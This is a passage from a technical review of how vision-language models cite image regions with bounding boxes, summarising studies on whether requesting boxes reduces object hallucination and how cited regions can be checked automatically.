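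> Is there a magazine in the image? Set `status` to "found", "absent" or "not visible". Use "not visible" if the place where it would be is hidden, blurred or cut off. In `boxes`, list one box for each magazine. Leave the list empty unless the status is "found".

The status comes first, like the presence field in the crack example. The request still names the magazine, so an open request may be safer, such as "What, if anything, is the person on the bench holding? Give a box for it."

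A model that is allowed to decline may still do so when it shouldn't. The prompts in *DocAttriBench* allow "I don't know" or an empty box, and InternVL3.5-2B replied "I don't know" to the question about the South African stamp even though the page contained the answer. For the training data, De Grandis and colleagues kept only questions whose answer they could tie to a clear region, so an empty box is never the right response in training. A model trained on these data may become good at locating evidence without any practice at reporting that there is none.

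### Claims that no single box can show

A single bounding box works well as a citation for "The bag is red", but many claims depend on several regions, the whole image or the absence of something.

| Claim | What to cite | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no fork on the table." | The table, marked as the area searched | Whether the model overlooked a fork |
| "There are three waterlilies." | One box for each waterlily | Whether there is a fourth |
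| "The newspaper is to the left of the bag." | Both objects | Whether each box has the right label |
| "It has been raining." | Wet pavement, open umbrellas | Whether something else explains them |
| "Capacity grew by 0.512 million tons." | The passages that give the two capacities | Whether the subtraction is right |

When the claim is that a fork is absent, the box marks the area searched instead of an object, so it needs its own label, such as `searched`. Otherwise a reader will expect to find a fork inside it. If the claim covers the whole image, a box adds nothing.

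Counts are easier to check. *Youtu-VL* supports a "detect-then-count" mode, in which the model lists the objects with their positions before giving the total. A program can compare the total with the length of the list, and a person can look for duplicates. The positions can't prove that the list is complete, because that would require showing that the image contains no other objects of that kind.

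A program can confirm from the coordinates that one box is to the left of another, but not that one object is behind another or that a person is holding an object. For those claims, the reader needs to see both objects and the space between them. Roy and colleagues give their model the full image as well as the cited region because a crop loses the context. They also split captions into small claims and label each one as an object, attribute, action, relation, count or negation. A developer could use similar labels to decide how many boxes to expect for each claim.

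A judgment about the whole scene is usually an inference from details, and the model can cite the details. If it can't name any, "whole image" is more honest than a box around an arbitrary part. Calculations need no box of their own, and the CiteVQA prompt exempts them. These rules fit into a few lines that can follow any of the templates for boxes:

> Give as many boxes as the statement needs. If you say something is absent, box the area you searched and label it "searched". If you judge the whole scene, cite the details you relied on, or write "whole image". For a calculation, box only the numbers that go into it.

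Little is known about how well models follow such rules. De Grandis and colleagues discarded questions whose evidence lay in more than one region, so the scores above cover only claims whose evidence fits in a single box.

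## Whether asking for regions reduces fabrication

Citing an image region helps the reader check a claim, but it might also change what the model claims. A model that has to find a fork before mentioning it should be less likely to invent one. Papers often conflate three ways to apply this idea. Developers can train a model to locate objects, users can ask an existing model for bounding boxes when it answers, or a separate detector can supply the boxes. A detector gives the model new information, which a request for boxes doesn't, so success with a detector is weak evidence that asking for boxes works.

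### Training a model to locate objects

Geigle and colleagues tested training and requests separately. They built VLMs on three language models: Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 3, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the smaller Phi-3-mini. A fourth VLM used Vicuna with a different connecting network. The base version of each one learned from captions and yes-or-no questions. Three other versions also learned one or both of these localization tasks:

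- *referring expressions*: give the box for a described region, or describe the region in a given box;
- *grounded captioning*: write a caption that includes a box for each object it mentions.

They tested all 16 models on 5,000 MSCOCO images and on 5,386 images from Objects365, which has labels for 365 kinds of object and which the models had not trained on. CHAIR's synonym list covers only the 80 MSCOCO kinds, so Geigle and colleagues matched phrases to labels by meaning instead. The table gives the percentage of invented objects (CHAIR_i) in short captions:

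| Language model | MSCOCO, base | MSCOCO, both tasks | Objects365, base | Objects365, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Vicuna | 3.7 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| Vicuna, other connector | 4.7 | 5.2 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

Llama 3 improved by two points on Objects365, but the two Vicuna models got slightly worse. The average change across all twelve comparisons with a base model, including those with only one task, was −0.05 points on MSCOCO and −0.4 on Objects365. Long captions showed no consistent benefit either.

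The models did learn to locate objects. Adding grounded captioning to referring expressions raised the share of boxes that Vicuna placed correctly from 62% to 74% on one standard test, but Vicuna did not hallucinate fewer objects.

On POPE-style existence questions, training on referring expressions alone raised accuracy for adversarial absent objects and lowered it for random ones, in all four VLMs and on all three sets of questions. A greater tendency to answer "no" would produce this pattern. It would reduce errors about adversarial objects but add errors about objects that are present, and the models already answer "no" for most random objects, so there is little room to improve on those. The paper doesn't report how often each model answered "yes", so this explanation is only a guess.

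These were small models with modest training, and Geigle and colleagues can't rule out a benefit at larger scale. *PostAlign* (2025) reports substantially fewer invented objects and attributes when a model is trained to produce boxes and object outlines. But it measures this on question sets, including POPE, and partly credits the rejection of negative samples. Referring expressions always describe something in the image, so they provide no negative samples, which may be the more important difference.

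### Asking for boxes in a caption

For the second test, Geigle and colleagues took the eight models that had learned grounded captioning and changed only the prompt. The ordinary prompt was "Briefly describe the image." The other was "Describe the image and include the bounding box coordinates for every mentioned object." The table gives the average for the ordinary prompt and the range of changes across the eight models, in percentage points:

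| Measure | MSCOCO, ordinary prompt | Change with boxes | Objects365, ordinary prompt | Change with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented objects (CHAIR_i) | 3.8 | −1.08 to +0.51 | 13.4 | −2.37 to −0.01 |
| Labelled objects mentioned (coverage) | 54.7 | −8.13 to −4.80 | 27.0 | −3.67 to −2.03 |
| Statements judged true (FaithScore) | 91.1 | +0.48 to +1.12 | 88.6 | −0.25 to +1.59 |

FaithScore uses a language model to split the caption into single statements and a VLM to check each one against the image, so it also covers colors, counts and relations.

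On MSCOCO, the change in invented objects is too small to interpret. Five of the eight models got slightly worse, and using the original synonym list instead of matching by meaning reverses the direction of the change in four of the eight. On Objects365, all eight models improved, but only by 1.1 points on average, and about 12% of the objects in the captions were still invented. The models even gave boxes for some invented objects, including a woman who wasn't in the picture.

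The request for boxes may not account for all of this change. The models had learned the ordinary prompt from MSCOCO captions and the box prompt from Flickr30k captions, which describe a different collection of photographs. The box prompt may therefore also have led the models to write in a different caption style that names fewer objects.

### Why saying less can look like seeing better

Suppose a model names three objects in every caption. The first two are each right 95% of the time, and the third, about which the model is less confident, is right 70% of the time. In 100 captions, it invents 5 + 5 + 30 = 40 of 300 objects, so its CHAIR_i is 13.3%. If a new prompt makes it leave out the third object, it invents 10 of 200, and its CHAIR_i falls to 5%. The model recognizes objects no better than before, and its captions have lost 70 real objects along with 30 invented ones.

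Omitting objects lowers CHAIR_i only if the omitted objects are more likely to be invented than the rest. Random omissions wouldn't lower it, because the numbers of real and invented objects would shrink in proportion. But the omitted objects usually are less reliable. When Geigle and colleagues asked the base Vicuna model for a detailed description of the Objects365 images, it named 7.2 objects per image instead of 1.9, and the share that were invented rose from 12% to 26%. Based on those averages, about 31% of the extra objects were invented.

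By the same arithmetic, asking for boxes on Objects365 took the eight models from about 25 invented objects per 100 captions to 20, and from about 161 real objects to 140. They lost four real objects for each invented one. Invented objects fell by 22% and real ones by 13%, so the models did drop the less reliable objects more often. Better recognition may have contributed, but more cautious selection would be enough to explain the figures. The trade may still be a good one for a reader who only needs the caption to be true.

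A stronger example comes from floating waste. Shuvo, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *WADE*, photographed ponds, canals and rivers in rural Bangladesh and asked VLMs to box and label every bottle, plastic bag and patch of algae, with about six objects per image. They tried adding rules for recognizing each category to the prompt, such as a rigid curved body, neck or cap for a plastic bottle. They also fine-tuned a model on boxes, labels and rules together. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the results were:

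| Setting | Boxes given per real object | Real objects found (%) | Invented share of objects (%) | Images with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes requested | 0.93 | 2.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| Boxes requested, with rules | 0.36 | 1.4 | 66.9 | 30.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.16 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 8.8 |

With the rules, the share of images containing an invented object fell by more than half. But the model also gave far fewer boxes and found only about half as many of the real objects, while the share of listed objects that were invented barely changed. Counting images exaggerates the benefit because an image counts as free of inventions when the model lists no objects for it.

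After fine-tuning, the model found more real objects and a smaller share of the objects it reported were invented, as we would expect from better recognition. This doesn't contradict the captioning experiment. Shuvo and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same kinds of waste and didn't train a version without boxes, so they can't tell whether the boxes, the labels or the rules helped. Every setting also asked for boxes, so they can't measure the effect of asking for them.

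### Regions from an outside detector

A detector may find something the VLM missed, but it can also make mistakes that the VLM then accepts.

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *GroundCount*, tested this on yes-or-no questions about counts, such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?" They ran an object detector, YOLOv13x, on each image and added its findings to the prompt as text. Each line gave an object, its rough position and the detector's confidence, for example "person 1 lower-left: 0.92". They tested five small VLMs with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

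Accuracy rose by 6.2 to 7.5 points in four of the five models. The best of them, Ovis2.5-2B, went from 74.7% without the list to 81.3% with it, while the detector alone scored 72.8%. The smallest model, InternVL3.5-1B, dropped from 64.0% to 62.5%.

In one photograph, a bowl partly hides another. Without the list, Qwen3-VL-2B found one bowl, kept rechecking the image, and never reached an answer. With the list, it looked for the second bowl and found it.

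The gains depended on a strict detector. By default, Chen and colleagues listed only objects detected with a confidence of at least 0.5. When they lowered this threshold to 0.3, which let in many more false detections, accuracy fell in all five models. Ovis2.5-2B dropped to about 66% and Molmo2-4B to 58%, both well below their scores without a list. A false entry seems to mislead the model much as a false premise in a question does, since the prompt presents the object as being there. For this purpose, a detector that misses some objects is safer than one that reports absent ones.

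Chen, Chen and Hong (2025), in *GroundSight*, used a detector differently. Their 1,938 questions came from people wearing Meta's smart glasses and often required outside knowledge, such as "Who invented this kind of tape?" Grounding DINO located the relevant object, and the system cropped the image to it, searched a database of 900,000 images for matches and gave the results to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a second version, the model first wrote a description of the region in up to 10 words. They also fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to the kinds of question it usually got wrong. The last column below is calculated from the others:

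| Setup | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Correct when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 22.2 | 65.8 | 12.0 | 25 |
| Crop and search | 17.8 | 65.4 | 16.9 | 21 |
| Crop and search, region described first | 25.6 | 70.6 | 3.8 | 27 |
| Image only, fine-tuned to decline | 11.8 | 19.1 | 69.1 | 38 |
| All of these, with weak search matches removed | 9.0 | 13.9 | 77.1 | 39 |

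Cropping and searching lowered accuracy by more than four points. The search results may have caused the drop rather than the crop, because the image-only model had none. For a steamed bun with a pork filling, the search returned "blood soup", and the model wrote about that instead of the pork.

When the model described the region first, it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, mainly because it stopped responding "I don't know". The answers it gave were only slightly more reliable, with 27% correct compared with 25% when it had the image alone.

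In the paper's main result, hallucination fell from 65.8% to 13.9%, mostly because the system declined to answer. The complete system was correct on only 9% of questions. Its overall score was −0.049, where a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and "I don't know" as 0, so a system that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. The paper also counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong date for something the model had recognized correctly. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about fabrication.

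### Removing what the picture doesn't show

A detector can also limit what the model is allowed to describe. In *From Scenes to Elements*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,422 photographs of 71 landmarks in Macau and an expert description of each architectural element, such as a bell tower or a carved dove. The average photograph shows only 34% of its landmark's elements. Their system, GranuRAG, detects regions in the photograph, has a VLM match each one to an element and discards regions that match nothing. The model then receives only the matched elements' descriptions and an instruction to describe nothing else.

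Three judge models scored the replies out of 100, with 40% for coverage, 40% for faithfulness and 20% for coherence. GPT-4o's average rose from 52.7 to 75.4, and Qwen-VL-Max's from 54.7 to 83.9. Human graders, who didn't know which system had written each reply, also preferred GranuRAG's in most of 40 comparisons.

The ordinary models in this comparison received descriptions of every element of the landmark, including those out of view, so much of the gain may come from removing misleading text rather than from looking at regions. Another test supports this, because an accurate list of visible elements mattered more than the photograph. A model scored 72.1 with a correct list of visible elements and no photograph, 68.5 with the photograph and the full list of elements, and 74.6 with the photograph and GranuRAG's own list.

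The score combines coverage with faithfulness, so it doesn't measure the fabrication rate. A reply can score higher by covering more visible elements even if it invents as many details as before.

### Marks drawn on the image

A detector's findings can also go into the picture. Woo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination*, used SAM 2, a model that finds and outlines objects, to place marks such as boxes, circles and arrows on MSCOCO images. They also trained a small model, called a router, to choose the best mark for each image, or none. The percentage of invented objects in the captions was:

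| Model | No mark | Random mark | Best single mark | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 14.7 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.1 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

A random mark didn't help any of the four models, so marking objects isn't enough by itself. The router's choices reduced fabrication in all four, but raised accuracy on POPE by only 0.5 to 1.8 points.

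Woo and colleagues also report a much lower figure, 1.3% for GPT-4o, for an ideal router that always picks the mark that leads to the fewest fabrications. This figure is a poor guide to what marks could achieve, because captions vary from one version of an image to another, and the best of several will look good even if no mark helps on average.

They don't report object coverage, which matters because some options, such as cropping, remove part of the scene. For LLaVA-1.5, however, they had GPT-4o grade the descriptions. The best single mark lowered the grade for detail from 6.63 to 6.30 out of 10, which suggests that some of its benefit came from saying less. The router raised that grade to 6.86 while reducing fabrications further, so its benefit looks more genuine. They report no such check for the other three models.

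Text may also convey a detector's findings better than marks drawn on the image. In the counting experiment, Molmo2-4B scored 67.4% with the plain image, 71.1% with boxes drawn on it and 74.9% with the written list.

### Writing coordinates while reasoning

In grounded chain-of-thought, a model writes boxes or points as part of its reasoning before it answers. To decide whether a bag is to the left of a newspaper, it might write the coordinates of the bag, then those of the newspaper, and compare them. Models learn this from examples of reasoning that include coordinates, and often also from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and well-placed regions. Some versions also crop the image and process the crop again. Others write only the coordinates, which takes less compute but doesn't give the model a closer view.

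The quality of the training examples matters. *VGR* (2025) used an annotator model to check each box in its training data by comparing the box's contents with its description.

#### Effects on accuracy

Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, tested whether models use the coordinates they write. They replaced each set of coordinates with random numbers as soon as the model wrote it, then let the model continue from the altered text. If they had waited until the model finished reasoning, it could still have taken the answer from a sentence it had already written, such as "the bag is to the left of the newspaper."

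For four open models trained to reason with regions, making the coordinates wrong changed accuracy by less than one point on tests of spatial reasoning and fine detail. On counting questions, two of the four lost about three points. So a model can put precise coordinates into its reasoning even when its answers depend little on them.

They then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on matching examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote an explanation for each question to train one version, then edited a copy to include the correct coordinates to train the other. With supervised training alone, the coordinates made no significant difference on any of the nine tests of spatial reasoning and fine detail. After reinforcement learning, they significantly lowered accuracy on three of the nine, by 1.7 to 5.5 points. They helped only with counting, raising accuracy by 2.1 to 3.6 points on two tests.

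Yan and colleagues propose that coordinates are useful for things that are hard to identify in words. The phrase "the newspaper" already picks out one object, but a model counting identical birds needs another way to keep track of which ones it has counted. They tested this with counting, tracing and tracking tasks, and found that coordinates helped a lot when the objects had no labels but not when they were labeled. If this is right, asking for a box adds little to a question about one easily named object, the usual kind of question in tests of fabrication.

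#### Effects on fabrication

Those eleven tests score answers as right or wrong. A model can invent a detail in its reasoning and still answer correctly, so the scores can't show whether the reasoning contains fewer invented objects.

There is much less evidence on fabrication itself. *Ground What You See* (2026) aims to prevent hallucinations by training a model to locate the relevant regions and write a caption before it reasons. The model earns a reward if a separate language model can answer the question from the caption alone. This reward encourages captions that contain the needed information, but it involves no check of the caption against the image, so an invented detail lowers the reward only if it affects the answer.

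*CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2025) instead checks the reasoning afterwards. It splits the reasoning into separate statements, looks for visual evidence for each one, and removes or corrects unsupported ones before the final answer. Yi and Shang illustrate the reduction in hallucination with examples.

Research on medical images suggests why training on visual reasoning may not be enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a model trained on images with reinforcement learning and found that, in 60.9% of the replies whose reasoning made visual claims, the answer didn't depend on the image. The claims were not necessarily false, since a model can describe an image correctly and still get its answer from the question. But the model had learned to refer to the image more reliably than it had learned to use it. The study didn't test boxes, although the random-coordinate experiment points to a similar problem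 with them.

### Current frontier models

There seems to be no published experiment that compares how much a current frontier model fabricates about the same images with and without a request for boxes. The commercial models in the study of drawn marks, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and that study supplied the marks instead of asking the models for regions.

*GAVEL* (2026) tests a related skill, finding and explaining errors in existing captions. GPT-5 gave the best explanations of the models compared, while GPT-5 mini tended to draw boxes that were too large. A model that can spot errors in existing captions is useful for checking, but it may still make the same errors in its own.

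Newer models vary widely in how well they locate objects. Yan and colleagues built BrickVision, a test in which models answer with points to questions about objects that have no labels or easily described positions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15.5%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7%. Results from the small models of 2024 may therefore not apply to Astra. But better localization didn't lead to fewer fabrications in those small models, so Astra's higher score isn't evidence that asking it for boxes would help.

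## How a cited region is checked

A person can check a single box by looking at it, but checking boxes across thousands of images has to be automated. The checks that need the least computation catch boxes that cannot be right. Others need more computation and test whether the region supports the claim and whether the answer depends on the region.

Geigle and colleagues published three captions that make good test cases. One of their Vicuna models wrote them when asked for boxes, and each contains an error:

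- "An artistic painting of a woman with a vase." The picture has no woman, but the model drew a box for her.
- "Two elephants are in a field with water." The second box surrounds an animal, but it is a rhinoceros.
- "A black bird is eating a peeled apple out of a pot." The box does contain an apple, but the apple isn't peeled.

With the ordinary prompt, the same model described the third picture as a bird standing in "a pot of food". The apple and the false detail about it appeared only in the caption with boxes.

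### Valid coordinates

A program can first check that the reply contains four numbers, that the left edge is smaller than the right and the top smaller than the bottom, and that the box lies inside the image. This takes almost no computation and catches broken replies and some mix-ups of scale, since pixel values read on a scale of 0 to 1 land far outside the image. It doesn't catch mix-ups that leave the box inside the image, such as the misread newspaper box, which missed the newspaper.

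All three captions would pass too, because a box around nothing can have perfectly valid coordinates.

Some programming interfaces also report the probability of each token. These probabilities measure the model's confidence in its coordinates with little extra computation, but they only weakly indicate whether a box is right. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, compared right and wrong boxes from six open models. When a wrong box and a right box were picked at random, the wrong one had the lower average probability 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

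### An independent detector

The next check gives the image and the object's name to a separate detector, such as Grounding DINO, and compares the detector's box with the cited one, using the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. A good detector should find no woman in the painting. For the field, it helps to give the detector both "elephant" and "rhinoceros" and see which scores higher, because with "elephant" alone it may box the rhinoceros as the closest match.

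The apple passes this check because there is an apple in the box. Detectors find objects, so they miss most errors about attributes, actions and relations. They also make mistakes, as when Grounding DINO misidentified a shopping bag as a handbag.

A detector can also find an object of the right kind that isn't the one described. If the claim concerns the man by the door and the picture has four men, the detector can find a man in a box around any of them. Cui and colleagues tested boxes for descriptions that single out one object. On three models, they added a detector's disagreement with the written box to an existing error score and found no detectable improvement in spotting boxes around the wrong object. The detector might still be useful alone, but it added little information to the existing score.

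### A description without the claim

A VLM can also describe the region without seeing the claim, and a program can then compare the description with the claim. The prompt should be neutral, such as "Describe what is inside the red box", and start a new conversation so that the original caption isn't in the context.

A competent model would probably describe the second animal as a rhinoceros. The apple is harder to check, because "a green apple in a pot" neither confirms nor contradicts "peeled". A narrower question, such as "What does the surface of the fruit look like?", would settle whether the apple is peeled without mentioning peeling.

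Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoV*, turned this check into a complete correction method. Woodpecker, a system from 2023, already removed hallucinations from finished text, but it relied on outside expert models to do so. In R-CoV, short for Region-aware Chain-of-Verification, the VLM locates and describes the objects itself:

1. The VLM answers the question or describes the image.
2. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the experiments) lists the objects that the reply mentions.
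3. For each object, the VLM receives an instruction to locate it and return a box.
4. A program draws the box on the image as a thin red line. The VLM then describes that region seven times, with a prompt that gives the coordinates but not the object's name.
5. GPT-3.5 reads each description and decides whether it mentions the object.
6. GPT-3.5 rewrites the reply and removes the objects that failed.

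Let $L$ be the number of descriptions, and let $v_j$ be 1 if description $j$ mentions the object and 0 if it doesn't. The score for object $e$ in step 5 is

$$V(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} v_j$$

The object fails if $V(e)$ is below 0.1. With seven descriptions, one mention gives a score of 1/7 (about 0.14), so an object fails only if none of the seven mentions it.

Step 3 has the fault described earlier, since "Locate the handbag" assumes there is a handbag. Here the fault is useful, because the VLM boxes whatever it had mistaken for the object. When told to locate objects that weren't in the image, LLaVA-1.5 boxed a hand for a handbag, a skier for a backpack and a car for a truck. When it then described those regions, it didn't mention the invented objects. A person can also see from the box how the error arose.

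### How well R-CoV works

The table shows results without and with R-CoV, in percent. The two POPE error columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores, with the same formula as in the experiments with users' opinions.

| Model | POPE accuracy | Absent objects accepted | Present objects denied | Invented objects in captions (CHAIR_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.6 → 87.0 | 94 → 12 | 1 → 14 | 32.1 → 21.7 |
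| MiniGPT-4 | 78.4 → 85.9 | 29 → 7 | 14 → 22 | 13.0 → 9.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.0 → 91.6 | 19 → 5 | 7 → 12 | 16.2 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.2 → 88.0 | 1 → 3 | 27 → 21 | 8.3 → 6.9 |

The three older models answered "yes" to far fewer questions about absent objects, but they also answered "no" more often about objects that were present. mPLUG-Owl's very large gain comes mostly from correcting its tendency to answer "yes" to nearly everything.

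Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the four, shows the opposite pattern. R-CoV raised its accuracy by making it recognize more of the objects that were present, but the number of absent objects it accepted also rose, from 4 to 14 out of 450. Its higher POPE score is therefore not evidence of less fabrication.

The captions are better evidence, because invented objects became rarer in all four models. The F1 score for captions, which also reflects how many real objects they mention, rose by 1 to 4 points, so the improvement didn't come just from mentioning fewer objects. The sample seems small, though. The share of captions with an invented object is always an even whole percentage, which suggests 50 captions per model. For Qwen2.5-VL this share fell from 42% to 30%, which would be a drop from 21 captions to 15.

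R-CoV makes 15 extra calls for each object: one to request a location, seven to generate descriptions and seven to check them. Listing the objects and rewriting the reply add two more, so a question about one object takes 17 extra calls and a caption with five objects takes 77. Using three descriptions instead of seven reduces the count for one object to 9, but lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 91.6% to 88.3%. Xie and colleagues found that R-CoV needed about 13 seconds per question on one GPU before it did better than the uncorrected model.

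GPT-3.5 isn't essential. When LLaVA-1.5 did all six steps alone, it scored 89.9%, which is still about three points above its uncorrected score.

Xie and colleagues also varied the threshold. When an object needed two mentions out of seven to be kept, accuracy fell to 88.8%. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 both require three mentions, so they should give the same result, but the reported accuracies are 87.0% and 87.7%. Differences of less than one percentage point in these experiments are probably due to chance.

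### Lost context and shared errors

Cropping the region seems a natural way to make the model look at it, but it can do more harm than good. In step 4, Xie and colleagues compared three ways to show the region to LLaVA-1.5:

| What the model receives | POPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full image, coordinates only in the prompt | 89.7 |
| Full image with the box drawn on it | 91.6 |
| Crop of the region | 83.9 |

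The uncorrected model scored 87.0%, so checking with crops was worse than not checking. By the same formula as before, the model with crops denied that roughly 30% of the objects present were there. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the loss of context. A few centimeters of curved wood are hard to recognize as a chair unless the table beside them is visible. A tight or misplaced box makes this worse, because it can cut off part of the object.

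Another weakness of R-CoV is that the same VLM writes the reply, draws the box and describes the region. If it can't tell a rhinoceros from an elephant, it may well describe "an elephant" all seven times. Cui and colleagues measured how often errors persist through this kind of repetition by asking four Qwen models for the same box again under seven changes, such as shifting the image, adding noise or sampling a new answer. Between 21% and 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place all seven times.

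A checker from a different developer is less likely to repeat the same error, although models trained on similar pictures may still share some.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A region is sufficient for an answer if a model can reach the answer from that region alone. It is necessary if the model can no longer reach the answer once the region is hidden. Let $f(q, I)$ be the model's answer $a$ to question $q$ about image $I$. Let $I_R$ be the crop of region $R$, and $I_{-R}$ the image with $R$ masked. Then

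$$R \text{ is sufficient if } f(q, I_R) = a$$

$$R \text{ is necessary if } f(q, I_{-R}) \neq a$$

A region can be sufficient for a claim without being necessary, and vice versa. If a corridor has two exit signs, either sign is sufficient to show that there is an exit sign, but neither is necessary. For the claim that the newspaper is to the left of the bag, the box around the newspaper is necessary but not sufficient, since the bag isn't in it.

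To test sufficiency, a program sends the crop and the question to a fresh model, which is allowed to reply "I don't know". A good region may fail because the crop has lost its context, and a useless one may pass because the question is guessable. Asking the same question with no image and comparing the answers helps detect guessing. The program also needs a limit on box size, because oversized boxes pass too easily. A box around the whole image, for example, is always sufficient, and it counts as necessary whenever the question can't be guessed.

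To test whether a cited region is necessary, a program covers it with a plain rectangle and repeats the question. Covering any part of an image can affect a model's answer, so the program should also cover an unrelated region of the same size for comparison. The test misses good evidence when the image contains a second copy of it, or when the rest of the scene makes the answer obvious. For example, a model may still describe a covered steering wheel because the picture shows the inside of a car. CiteVQA also used masking to build its benchmark.

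The three captions illustrate a more basic limit of masking. Nobody seems to have run all these checks on them, so the table shows what a competent detector and checker would probably find.

| Check | Invented woman | Rhinoceros called an elephant | Apple called peeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid coordinates | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Independent detector | Caught | Caught if it can tell the animals apart | Missed |
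| Description without the claim | Caught | Caught | Caught only if it mentions the peel |
| Question about the crop alone | Caught | Caught | Caught if the question is about the peel |
| Masking | Depends on the cause | Missed | Missed |

If a program hides the rhinoceros, the model will probably count one elephant instead of two. This change shows that the region was necessary for the original answer, even though that answer was false. Hiding the apple also removes the peeled apple from the caption. In the painting example, hiding the box should remove the woman if the model mistook a shape inside it for her, but she may stay if the model added her because it associates women with vases.

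Masking shows whether the model used the evidence it cited, but not whether its answer is true. Someone who only needs to catch fabrications can use the description or the crop without masking.

### Whether the cited region affects the answer

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. In one experiment, they replaced each crop in the finished reasoning with a crop from the wrong place that overlapped the original very little. In another, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the written reasoning. In both, the model then gave its answer.

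They also had GPT-4o judge the crops. Crops were relevant if they supported the model's answer, and sufficient if GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops and their coordinates alone. The last column of the table gives results for a model that Liu and colleagues trained to choose better crops. All results are for V*, the set of questions about fine detail.

| Measure | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | Trained for better crops |
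|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with a mistake in the text (points) | −13.1 | −8.2 | −17.8 |
| Change in accuracy with wrong crops (points) | −1.0 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| Relevant crops (%) | 50.0 | 26.2 | 61.3 |
| Sufficient crops (%) | 59.4 | 41.0 | 75.9 |

Wrong crops made no statistically significant difference to DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner on V* or on a second benchmark with very large images. DeepEyes answered 89% of the V* questions correctly, far more than its sufficient crops could explain.

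Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that the models don't check their text against the crop before answering. It can't quite show their broader conclusion, that the models largely ignore the visual evidence. The researchers changed the crops only after the reasoning was complete, so the models could still take the answer from their own text, which the original crop may have influenced. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem in their test with random coordinates. The mistakes that Liu and colleagues inserted were also unusually damaging, because each one pointed to a specific wrong option.

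On V*, the judge's ratings agreed with human ratings about 90% of the time for both relevance and sufficiency. Crops did much worse on questions about the positions of objects, which need more than one object in view, than on questions about a single object. DeepEyes's crops were sufficient for 85% of attribute questions but only 19% of spatial-relation questions.

The training confirmed that sufficiency alone is a poor target. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the model only for sufficient crops, it learned to make very large ones, sometimes cropping the entire image. They fixed this by rewarding smaller crops more. The trained model also depended slightly more on its crops. Its drop of 3.7 points on V* was statistically significant, but its average drops of 0.6 and 1.7 points on the large images were not.

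### Whether it affects the right answer

Evidence can change an answer in the wrong direction. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a picture where a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A close-up of the red umbrella supports the answer "red" if the question is about the woman's umbrella, but should have no effect if it is about the boy's.

The paper's benchmark, CROSS-Bench, has 28,000 questions, each with two to five possible answers. For 960 of them, the researchers measured how extra visual evidence changed the probability of each answer. They then switched to a new question and its matching evidence, and checked whether the effect moved to the new answer or stayed on the old one. Suppose evidence about the boy's umbrella raises the probability of "blue" by 30 percentage points. After the switch to the question about the woman, "red"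 should rise by a similar amount and "blue" shouldn't rise. If "red" rises by 15 points, the transfer is 15/30, or 0.5. If "blue" still rises by 6 points, the leakage is 6/30, or 0.2.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without extra evidence | 64.9 | – | – |
| DeepEyes | 75.1 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, evidence in the prompt | 70.7 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
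| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Unconstrained Fusion | 84.6 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RIVET | 83.3 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Unconstrained Fusion and RIVET are small trained components that combine the evidence with the model's original probabilities. RIVET, the paper's own method, tracks which object each piece of evidence is about and weighs it separately for each possible answer. Unconstrained Fusion was slightly better on accuracy alone, but it used the evidence worse than RIVET, since most of its effect stayed with the old answer after the switch.

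Of these methods, only putting the evidence in the prompt needs no training. It raised accuracy by about six points, but its effect hardly moved to the new answer after the switch. A better score after adding a detector's findings to a prompt therefore does not prove that the model is using them properly.

The transfer and leakage figures cover only questions where the evidence had made the right answer more likely, and this set of questions differs between systems. RIVET still did better than Unconstrained Fusion on the questions shared by both. The test also needs a fixed list of answers and known relations between objects, so it can't be applied to free-form descriptions.

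### Finding the error in a caption

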